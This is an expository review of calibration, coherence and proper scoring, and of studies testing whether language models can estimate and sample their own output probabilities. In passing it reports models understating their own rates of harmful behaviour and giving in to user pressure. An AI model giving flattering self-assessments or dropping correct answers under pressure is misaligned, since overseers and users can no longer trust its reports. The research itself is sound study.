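Suppose a bettor sees only the number 0.6 and can buy or sell a bet on the event at that price. If the estimates are calibrated, the bet is worth 0.6 on average, so the bettor gains nothing on average from buying or selling. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes the same property from the user's side. Someone who relies on a calibrated forecaster to pick out favorable bets can't lose money in the long run.

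Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this to other decisions. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, taking the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 0.25. With calibrated forecasts, someone who follows this rule can work out their total loss in advance by adding up the expected losses, and no other cut-off would have given them a smaller total. The result assumes that the losses are the same every day. If getting wet is worse on windy days, the forecasts also have to be calibrated on windy days separately.

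A bettor who has information beyond a calibrated model's stated probability can still win, and sometimes that information is just another of the model's own estimates.

### Calibrated, incoherent and dominated

Suppose a model either produces output A or doesn't. The chance of A is 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half. The model always estimates the chance of A at 0.6, but its estimates for not-A are exactly right.

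| | First half of prompts | Second half of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True chances of A and not-A | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Estimates | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Squared error of the estimates | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Projected estimates | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error after projection | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The estimates for A are calibrated because A happens 60% of the time overall. The estimates for not-A are calibrated because each one equals the true chance. Combining the two series doesn't reveal a problem either, because the model's estimate is 0.6 in three situations, where the chances are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and those chances average 0.6.

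Yet every pair is incoherent. On the first half of the prompts, a bettor can buy bets on both A and not-A for a total of 0.80 and collect 1. On the second half, the bettor can sell both bets for a total of 1.20 and pay out 1. The bettor is guaranteed a profit of 0.10 per unit staked on every prompt. Every pair is also dominated, because projection reduces its squared error by 0.02 whatever the true chances are.

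If a model is calibrated, a bettor who sees only its estimate for A can't make money on average. But a bettor who also sees the estimate for not-A can tell which half the prompt belongs to. In the first half, a bet on A is worth 0.8 but is priced at 0.6.

Projection makes the estimates more accurate, but they are no longer calibrated. When the new estimate for A is 0.7, A happens 80% of the time, and when it is 0.5, A happens 40% of the time. The new estimates for not-A are also off by 0.1.

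The original estimates do fail a broader test. In Höltgen's general definition, estimates are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. The usual definition requires this only for sets in which every estimate has the same value. On 100 prompts from the first half, the estimates for A and not-A add up to 80, but exactly 100 of the events happen. On 100 prompts from the second half, they add up to 120, so the errors cancel over the whole population. Höltgen shows that estimates can be calibrated on certain mixed sets of this kind only if they obey the probability axioms.

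As before, a margin of 0.1 on each price would remove the guaranteed profit, but a bettor who knows which half a prompt belongs to would still gain 0.1 on average from a bet on A. A margin of 0.2 would prevent that. According to *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020), a margin of that size suits someone who claims only that the chance is within 0.2 of the stated number.

### Undominated but uncalibrated

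Now suppose the model assigns (0.5, 0.5) on every prompt, and nobody knows which half a prompt belongs to. These estimates obey the probability axioms and lie on the segment between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), so they satisfy both criteria. But they are not calibrated, because A happens 60% of the time when the model assigns it 0.5.

A coherent forecaster can be certain that it is calibrated and be wrong. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who starts with coherent probabilities for every possible sequence of events, and updates them as the events occur, must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, shows that calibration is nevertheless rare among the possible sequences in a topological sense, which doesn't depend on the forecaster's own probabilities. For example, the forecaster is miscalibrated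 if snow falls on exactly the days when the forecast gives it less than a 0.5 chance. The output that occurs only if its estimate is low follows the same rule.

### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score measures calibration and something else besides. Group the estimates by their value, and let f(x) be the fraction of events that happen among those given probability x. The average Brier score is then

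average of (x − f(x))² + average of f(x)(1 − f(x)).

The first part of the score is 0 if the estimates are calibrated. The second part, called refinement or sharpness, is low if the estimates separate events that nearly always happen from events that rarely do. Always stating the overall frequency makes the first part 0 but does poorly on the second.

| Estimates in the example | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
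|---|---|---|---|
| A, originally (always 0.6) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A, after projection (0.7 or 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Not-A, originally (0.2 or 0.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Not-A, after projection (0.3 or 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Projection raises the calibration parts by 0.02 and lowers the refinement parts by 0.04, so the total falls from 0.44 to 0.42. The estimate for A improves because it now includes information that was previously only in the estimate for not-A.

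An evaluator with records of past outputs could then recover the calibration by replacing each projected estimate with the frequency recorded for that estimate. This changes 0.7 to 0.8 for A and 0.3 to 0.2 for not-A, and the other half can be corrected by the same method. The resulting estimates equal the exact chances and have a total Brier score of 0.40. Recalibrating the original estimates one series at a time would not have changed them, because each series was already calibrated.

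### Calibrating whole sets of estimates

A stronger kind of calibration, called full calibration, does imply coherence. It groups prompts by the whole set of estimates that the model gives, instead of by one estimate, and requires the average chances in each group to match that set. The estimates in the example are not fully calibrated, since the average chances among prompts with estimates of (0.6, 0.2) are (0.8, 0.2). Fully calibrated estimates are averages of true chances, so they obey the probability axioms and allow no Dutch book on the outputs.

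A fully calibrated estimator can still fail the accuracy criterion if it has information about the individual prompt. In the example, a model that always estimates (0.6, 0.4) is fully calibrated. But if its information shows that the chance of A on a given prompt is at least 0.7, then (0.7, 0.3) is closer to the truth in every case that remains possible.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider full calibration too strong a property to expect of language models in general. When there are many possible answers, even measuring it takes too much computation. They instead study a weaker property that concerns only a model's most common answer.

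### When are sampled answers calibrated?

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. This confidence estimates the chance that the model gives that answer, and the test compares it with the probability that the answer is correct. The test doesn't use any probabilities that the model states.

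More than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Their explanation starts with the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model's most common answer has a 70% share on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

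An adjustment of this kind has to begin with the first token, so before the model writes anything, it needs information about how likely it is to end up giving each answer, though not about which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that with this information, a small addition to the network could make the adjustment, but the claim that ordinary training would learn it remains a conjecture.

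The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in two situations, and calibration often failed in both:

- **After training on rewards or preferences.** Many models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained on pairs of better and worse answers did not.
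- **When the model reasons before answering.** A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

Training on rewards can break calibration without making answers worse, as the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time shows. A model that says "heads" on 70% of draws is semantically calibrated. Training it to be right as often as possible would make it always say "heads", which would raise its accuracy to 70% but its confidence to 100%.

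Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

Semantic calibration also depends on the sampling temperature. In the toy model with scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.665 at a temperature of 1 and 0.867 at 0.5, and at most one of these can match how often it is correct. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three instruction-trained models, the fixed temperatures researchers usually choose gave poorly calibrated results. Fitting one temperature on a separate set of questions improved calibration and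 worked better than more elaborate methods that adjust each token separately.

Measured calibration depends just as much on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed the text before them. The average token probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether these probabilities or the confidence the models stated in words looked better calibrated. A study of calibration therefore has to use the prompt that people will use in practice.

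### Lower confidence on easier questions

Matta and colleagues tested whether confidence scores are consistent with one another. Their main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and three measures of confidence: the probability the model stated, the probability it assigned to the token "True" when asked whether its answer was true or false, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

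The stated probabilities and the probabilities of the "True" token were almost always close to 1. When the model gave several different answers to one question, its stated probabilities for them should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. Agreement between samples always passes this test, because the shares of samples giving each answer add up to 1. None of the three measures was close to calibrated, but agreement came closest, with a typical calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.70 for the "True" token and 0.78 for stated probabilities.

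Matta and colleagues then used questions with two steps, such as asking for the capital of the country where someone was born. They compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the correct answer to the first. The second step alone should be easier, but in 31% of cases agreement between samples was lower for it than for the full question. Stated probabilities appeared to do better only because nearly all were close to 1.

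A coherent person could show the same pattern as the 31% that Matta and colleagues treat as violations of the probability axioms. Suppose someone is asked for the capital of the country where an author was born. They are 90% sure that the country is France and give the other 10% to Kazakhstan. They know that the capital of France is Paris, but they can't decide between Astana and Almaty for Kazakhstan. They therefore answer "Paris" with a confidence of 0.9. If they are then told that the author was born in Kazakhstan, their confidence in either city is only 0.5. Learning the country has made them less sure of the answer, even though their probabilities are coherent throughout.

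The result is even weaker evidence about estimates of output chances. The full question and the second step are different prompts, and no law of probability connects a model's chances of giving particular answers to each. Someone who estimated both chances perfectly would therefore reproduce the whole 31%. Matta and colleagues recognize that sampling frequencies may differ from a model's confidence in being correct, but explicitly assume that the two coincide.

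Their experiments show that calibration can improve while consistency gets worse. They compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback. The further-trained version had a lower calibration error when confidence was measured by sample agreement (0.325, down from 0.365), but the discrepancy between its confidence in two-step questions and its confidence in the separate steps was 15% larger.

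### Training with proper scores

Developers can train models to state better probabilities by using a proper scoring rule, which rewards refinement as well as calibration. In the earlier example, always saying 0.6 for A gives an average Brier score of 0.24, and saying 0.8 or 0.4 as appropriate improves it to 0.20.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

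p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% probability of being correct has an expected reward of −0.24 at best, while deliberate nonsense with a confidence of 0 gets 0. Adding the reward for correctness raises the expected reward for the 60% answer to 0.36 and leaves the reward for nonsense at 0. Adding it to the logarithmic score isn't enough, because the 60% answer, given with honest confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.07, still less than the nonsense gets. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with other proper scores if their penalties are bounded, but the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded.

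They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

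The training also made confidence more coherent, though not reliably. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. The totals were close to 1 for the kind of question used in training and exceeded 1 for other kinds, though by less than after ordinary training.

A model that reached the best possible score on every question would be coherent, because it would state the true probabilities given its information. But the reward scores each answer separately, so nothing directly corrects inconsistencies between answers when training falls short of that optimum. This agrees with Dragonevskiy's finding that a Brier penalty alone did not reduce the guaranteed profit.

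### Scoring a probability against repeated samples

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related responses. In one of their proposals, a model states how likely it is to answer a question correctly before answering it. The evaluator samples many of the model's answers to that question, grades them, and uses a proper score to compare the stated probability with the share of correct answers.

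The probability of getting a question right is an output chance, with the grader as the parser. If the chance is p and the model states q, the expected squared difference between q and the share of correct answers in N draws is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

With one draw, this is the Brier score. With more draws, the second term shrinks and the score approaches the squared distance that the accuracy criterion uses. If p is 0.6, the second term is 0.24 for one draw and about 0.005 for fifty.

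Pres and colleagues note that their version needs an outside source of correct answers. Estimates of other output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to refuse a request or recommend a product, don't need one. The evaluator only has to sort the samples, and the same formula applies.

Repeated sampling also reveals errors that calibration misses. The model that always assigns 0.6 to A is calibrated over the population, but its squared error against repeated samples of any single prompt is 0.04 above the minimum. The best estimates for A are 0.8 on some prompts and 0.4 on the others. The shares of A and not-A in the same samples add up to 1, so the best estimates for the pair are also coherent.

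The score has a weakness as a training objective, because training on it changes the model's weights and therefore the probabilities the model is estimating. With few draws per question, the term p(1 − p)/N gives the model a small incentive to make its outputs more predictable, as in the case where stating an estimate changes the output. Pres and colleagues warn more generally that a model could satisfy a consistency objective with unhelpful responses, and recommend combining such objectives with ordinary training for helpfulness.

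## How accurately do language models estimate their own output chances?

Language models' estimates of their own output chances are often far off, and recent models have not clearly done better than older ones. Researchers have rarely asked models for these estimates directly. More often, they have tested whether a model can produce outputs with probabilities that a user has requested. That is a different skill, but the results show how a model's estimate of its own output chances can look sensible and still be badly wrong.

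### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

In one task from *Me, Myself, and π*, a model predicts how it will judge an ethical dilemma once it has reasoned about it. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. They then gave each model three prompts:

- **The target.** The model reasons step by step and states its probabilities of taking action A and action B. The average over ten runs is p.
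- **The prediction.** The model does not reason. It predicts the probabilities that it would state after reasoning, and the average over ten runs is p′.
- **The baseline.** The model states its probabilities for A and B at once, and the prompt does not mention any later reasoning. The researchers call this the "gut" answer, p*.

They measured the gap between target and prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

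KL(p‖p′) = p(A) log(p(A)/p′(A)) + p(B) log(p(B)/p′(B)),

which is the extra penalty that someone would expect under the logarithmic score from stating p′ when the right probabilities are p. If a model's reasoning leads to an average of (0.8, 0.2), a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) has a divergence of 0.026 and a gut answer of (0.5, 0.5) has one of 0.193.

The predictions from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to the target than its gut answers were, so the model was doing more than repeating its immediate opinion of the dilemma. Models also predicted each other, and a model's predictions about itself were generally better than the average of the other models' predictions about it (p = 0.021).

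That p-value covers four tasks together, including guessing which prompt led to a given text, so it doesn't establish an advantage on the dilemmas alone. The choice of dilemmas also favours self-prediction. If models disagree about a dilemma and each gives its own opinion as its prediction, a model will predict its own answer better than the other models will. The gut baseline guards against this, but a prompt that mentions careful reasoning might also improve the answer without any self-knowledge.

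The biggest problem is that the target is an average of probabilities the model wrote, not the chance of an output. Suppose a model ends all ten runs by giving A a probability of 0.6, but would pick A every time if it had to choose. A prediction of 0.6 would be perfect in this test but 0.4 too low as an estimate of the chance that the model picks A.

### Asking for the chance directly

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* includes a task called *Feature-Rate*, in which a model estimates the chance that its response to a prompt will have a given feature, such as a keyword or a certain length. The researchers sample the model's responses to the prompt and score the estimate by its squared distance from the observed rate.

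In one example, the prompt asked for a Python function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested. Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate the probability that its code would call at least one function from a list of built-ins. It answered 0.92, reasoning that programmers almost always use max() for this. One of five sampled responses called a listed function, and the other four tracked the maximum with an if-statement. The squared error was (0.92 − 0.20)², or 0.52.

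Five samples give only a rough idea of a chance, but if the true chance were 0.92, a set of five would contain at most one such response only about once in 5,000 tries. The researchers chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it isn't a typical error. The model's explanation describes how people usually write the function, but this model usually writes it differently.

Average errors can mislead when a feature is rare or almost universal. If edits to a prompt change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore subtracts the score of a dummy rule that ignores the individual case. For rates, this rule always predicts the model's average rate, so a model can beat it only by telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

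By this measure, the 18 models had some skill at predicting their own outputs, but far less than they could have had, and their ranking did not simply follow general ability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both incorrectly predicted that inserting a misleading statement into a school mathematics problem would not change their answers. After the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 switched from the right answer, 623, to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten.

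A model could also describe its chances in words, for example by writing that the answer is probably Paris but might be Toulouse. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) developed SelfReflect, a score for such summaries. They sample 50 answers to a question, then take further answers and hide one word at a time. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match.

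In 94% of cases, the score was higher for a complete summary than for one that left out some possibilities. A language model asked to judge the summaries directly favored the complete one in only 48%. When Kirchhof and colleagues applied the score to models' own summaries, even advanced reasoning models had trouble describing the range of answers they would give. The summaries became faithful when the model received a sample of its own answers to summarize. The information in those summaries came from counting outputs, which an outsider could also have done.

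### Does the estimate concern this model, or AI in general?

A model trained on a lot of text about AI systems might predict its own behaviour fairly well without using any information specific to itself. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with rates measured in nine evaluations. Each rate averages output chances over a group of prompts, such as all the questions on one school subject.

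They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 is no linear relationship.

| What the model sees | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

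The target model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with the target's behaviour, at 0.35. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which uses no self-predictions.

The evaluations behind these averages differ in how much the results vary from model to model. Models largely find the same school subjects hard, so there is little to know that is specific to any one model. In evaluations of whether an agent follows a company's policies, nearly all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Models predicted their own results poorly there too, although they saw only the opening of a long interaction.

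The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. These models were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not significantly more accurate at predicting themselves.

Correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall, so a model whose estimates are all 0.2 too low can have a perfect correlation. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured bias as well, and found that estimates from a description were too low by 0.19 on average. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B put its rate of giving in to pressure at 0% for every school subject. Such flattering estimates can satisfy both the accuracy-dominance and Dutch-book criteria. For example, a model satisfies both if it gives harmful behaviour a chance of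 0 and its absence a chance of 1, unless known facts rule those chances out.

### Privileged access

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that is unavailable to an outside observer who has seen the same record of its behaviour. To test for this, they usually train two models, A and B, on A's behaviour and check whether A predicts A's behaviour better than B does.

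The results conflict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an experiment by Binder and colleagues found such an advantage for predictions about hypothetical situations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. Access to a hidden reasoning trace could explain part of this effect, but the Gemma 3 models, which had no such trace, also showed it.

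*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the opposite result for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, training improved self-prediction in three families of models, but a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. The researchers did find an advantage for self-prediction when they compared Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on one task, so they concluded only that the advantage was inconsistent.

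Even if a model predicts its own outputs better than other models do, the advantage may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the argument that models are better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. On this view, a close copy would predict the model's outputs nearly as well.

A model's reports about itself may also come from stored facts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to random weights, then asked them to report those weights in a separate session. Untrained models could not guess the weights. Still, the trained models' reports might have come from a fact stored during training rather than from monitoring the decision. *Me, Myself, and π* contains a similar case. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer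 500 questions with arbitrary first and second words, the model became better at predicting those words, although the training included no questions about the model itself.

The source of an estimate doesn't matter under the accuracy criterion. A model that has stored that it refuses a certain request 30% of the time can estimate that chance perfectly. Privileged access would matter for prompts that nobody has sampled and for outputs too rare to measure by sampling. If a model has no such access, a user could just as well ask another model, preferably one that is better at forecasting.

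According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. They found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

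The second finding is not surprising, because the temperature is a setting of the sampler, not part of the network. But it limits what introspection could achieve, because even perfect access to the network's scores would not be enough to calculate the model's output chances without the temperature.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In another group of experiments, researchers give a model a distribution and ask it for a draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B every time. But when they asked it to state the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3.

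Jang and colleagues measured errors with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and equals 0.3 in this example. They tried ten prompts on five distributions. Eight prompts asked for one draw at a time, and their average distances were between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, either as probabilities or as a list of 20 draws, and both had an average distance of 0.03.

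The list works because the model composes it as a whole. Repeated lists had almost the same items in the same order, which would not happen if the model drew each item independently. When the list had only one item, the answers collapsed again.

One of the failed prompts told the model to use a standard algorithm, which was to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model followed the rule correctly, but the numbers it wrote in 200 responses were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Another prompt told the model how often it had given each answer in earlier runs and asked it to correct the imbalance, but the average distance was still 0.47.

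Raising the temperature could not produce the 70/30 split. With the instruction in the prompt, the score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B, so the split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2. The request for randomness had also made the model's output less random, since the gap without any instruction was 6.5.

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other models. The models' descriptions were never more than 0.05 from the target. The average error in their draws ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls.

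### Where the collapse comes from

Much of the collapse happens after a model's initial training on text. OLMo 2 is a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage, so Jang and colleagues could follow the change:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | 0.236 |
| Also trained on example answers | 0.321 |
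| Also trained on human preferences | 0.411 |
| Also trained on rewards for correct answers | 0.442 |

More training does not in itself make the estimates worse. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original model's 0.203, while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.540. Jang and colleagues also added the difference between the original and instruction-trained weights a quarter at a time. The error grew as they added more, and it kept growing past the full difference.

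In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in token probabilities. When asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66% of the probability on a single digit. The base model, trained only on text, gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%.

A likely reason is that later training usually rewards one answer at a time. A model then gets the most reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward, like the guesser who always says "heads". If a model is asked to give a certain answer 30% of the time and never does, a grader can't detect this from a single response.

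### A correct description can be a bad forecast

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in the request, not to estimate how often it would answer A, and its answer of 0.7 and 0.3 was correct. Similarly, the prompt in Arabi and colleagues' experiment said that a coin would land heads with probability 0.005, which describes the coin and not the model's own output chances.

Now suppose someone reads 0.7 and 0.3 as the model's estimates of its own output chances. They add up to 1, so there is no Dutch book against them. If the reader knows nothing else about the sampler, every pair of chances that adds up to 1 is possible, so the estimates are also undominated. But the true chances appear to be very close to 1 and 0. The squared error is then

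(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18.

These estimates meet both criteria when the set of possible chances is taken as given, but the 200 calls can narrow that set. If the chance of A were below about 0.985, a run of 200 As would have a probability under 5%. For someone who rules out chances that low, the original estimates are dominated, and the estimate of 0.7 should be raised to at least 0.985.

Opinion surveys provide a more realistic case, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When GPT-4o described how the American public would answer, its average distance from the real results was 0.22. When it answered as 100 different imaginary people, with one call for each, the distance was 0.46. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of person and question, 57% of combinations produced the same answer every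 time.

The description is therefore the better estimate of public opinion, but it would be a poor forecast of the model's answers when it plays those people. The distance between the description and the model's combined answers was 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of that gap could come from the difference between the two prompts, since only one of them mentions individual people.

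Smaller models may not even describe distributions well. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of six families. But when they asked it to list the outcome probabilities for unfamiliar distributions, its lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the correct ones, as far off as its draws.

### Mixed strategies in games

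The same problem affects models that have to be unpredictable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three open ones. In the simplest task, the model had to choose one letter with a probability given in the prompt and another letter otherwise. Each commercial model made 120 decisions at each of nine probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99.

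When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude and Gemini always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, whereas exact sampling would have chosen it about 166 times. If a model always chooses the likelier letter, a stated probability of 0.99 for that letter would be a nearly correct estimate of the model's own chance of choosing it, with a squared error of 0.0002 summed over both letters. A stated probability of two thirds would have an error of 0.22.

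The open models could also answer without reasoning, and Foster found that reasoning made their choices less random. For Qwen3.8, reasoning increased the average gap between requested and observed frequencies from 9 to 18 percentage points.

Foster also used a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other by avoiding a match. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and the row player's prize for Top and Left is multiplied by k. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other's two choices equally good. The column player's prizes don't depend on k, so the row player should choose Top half the time however large k is.

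With k = 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned first. In Goeree and Holt's original experiment, 96% of people chose Top. The models had often worked out the right probabilities. Foster read 20 replies that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave as the column player, and in every one the model calculated the equilibrium and then gave a reason for picking a single action.

An overall frequency near one half can hide the same behaviour. With k = 2, where neither action has an advantage, the commercial models playing as the row player chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster reversed the order in half of the prompts, so the models chose Top and Bottom about equally often. An estimate of 0.5 for Top would match that average but be off by nearly 0.5 for almost every individual prompt.

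When the models were shown their previous choices and told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six came close to the right frequency. But their choices were not random, because they balanced the letters by switching in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in about half.

An opponent can exploit such patterns. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at random on each of 1,024 separate requests. If the choice were truly random, an attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server would succeed 75% of the time. Against these models, the attacker's success rate was between 96.6% and 99.9%.

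The stated plan, a probability of 0.25 for each server, is coherent. But if the model actually inspects the least protected server with probability 0.001, a bettor who sells for 0.25 a bet that pays 1 on inspection gains 0.249 on average. This isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor loses 0.75 whenever the model inspects that server.

Giving models external random numbers largely solved the problem of choosing outputs at the probabilities they stated. Foster provided a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1, and the commercial models used it in every decision of the letter task. They chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, close to the expected 166. When a model uses the tool, its stated probability becomes a good estimate of its actual chance. In the game, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash drew a number in every decision at k = 2 but in only 38% at k = 8.

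### Training the outputs to match the statement

If a model states one probability and samples with another, developers can try to change either. Most of the training experiments change the sampling. This makes sense when the user has requested a particular distribution, because the mistake is then in the sampling, just as the mistake in Anscombe's example is in what the shopper buys and not in his shopping list.

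Arabi and colleagues train on the squared distance between a model's output chances and the requested ones, the same distance that Steeger's criterion uses. For each prompt, they sample a group of responses and give the response with outcome x a reward of

2 × (requested probability of x − frequency of x among the other responses).

The reward is positive for outcomes that appear too rarely and negative for those that appear too often. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Suppose the request is for 70% heads and a group of 64 responses has 63 heads and one tails. Each "heads" response gets 2 × (0.7 − 62/63) = −0.57, and the "tails" response gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The average is −0.55. Subtracting it leaves 1.15 for the "tails" response and −0.02 for each "heads" response, so training makes tails more likely.

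If all 64 responses are heads, they all get the same reward, so the subtraction leaves zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This method would therefore have almost no effect on a model that had collapsed as completely as GPT-4o did in the 70/30 test.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had not collapsed completely, and training reduced its chance of "Heads" for the 0.005 coin from 0.678 to 0.041. That is still eight times too high, but it is off by only 0.036. Leaving aside one family with many rare outcomes, training removed 79% of the excess error on the distributions it used and 67% on the same kinds of distribution with new parameters. On five unfamiliar kinds, it removed 36%. (Excess error is the distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.)

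The model kept its general abilities in this experiment. Standard supervised training on the exact probabilities fitted the training distributions better, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 10 percentage points and its score on an instruction-following test by 23.

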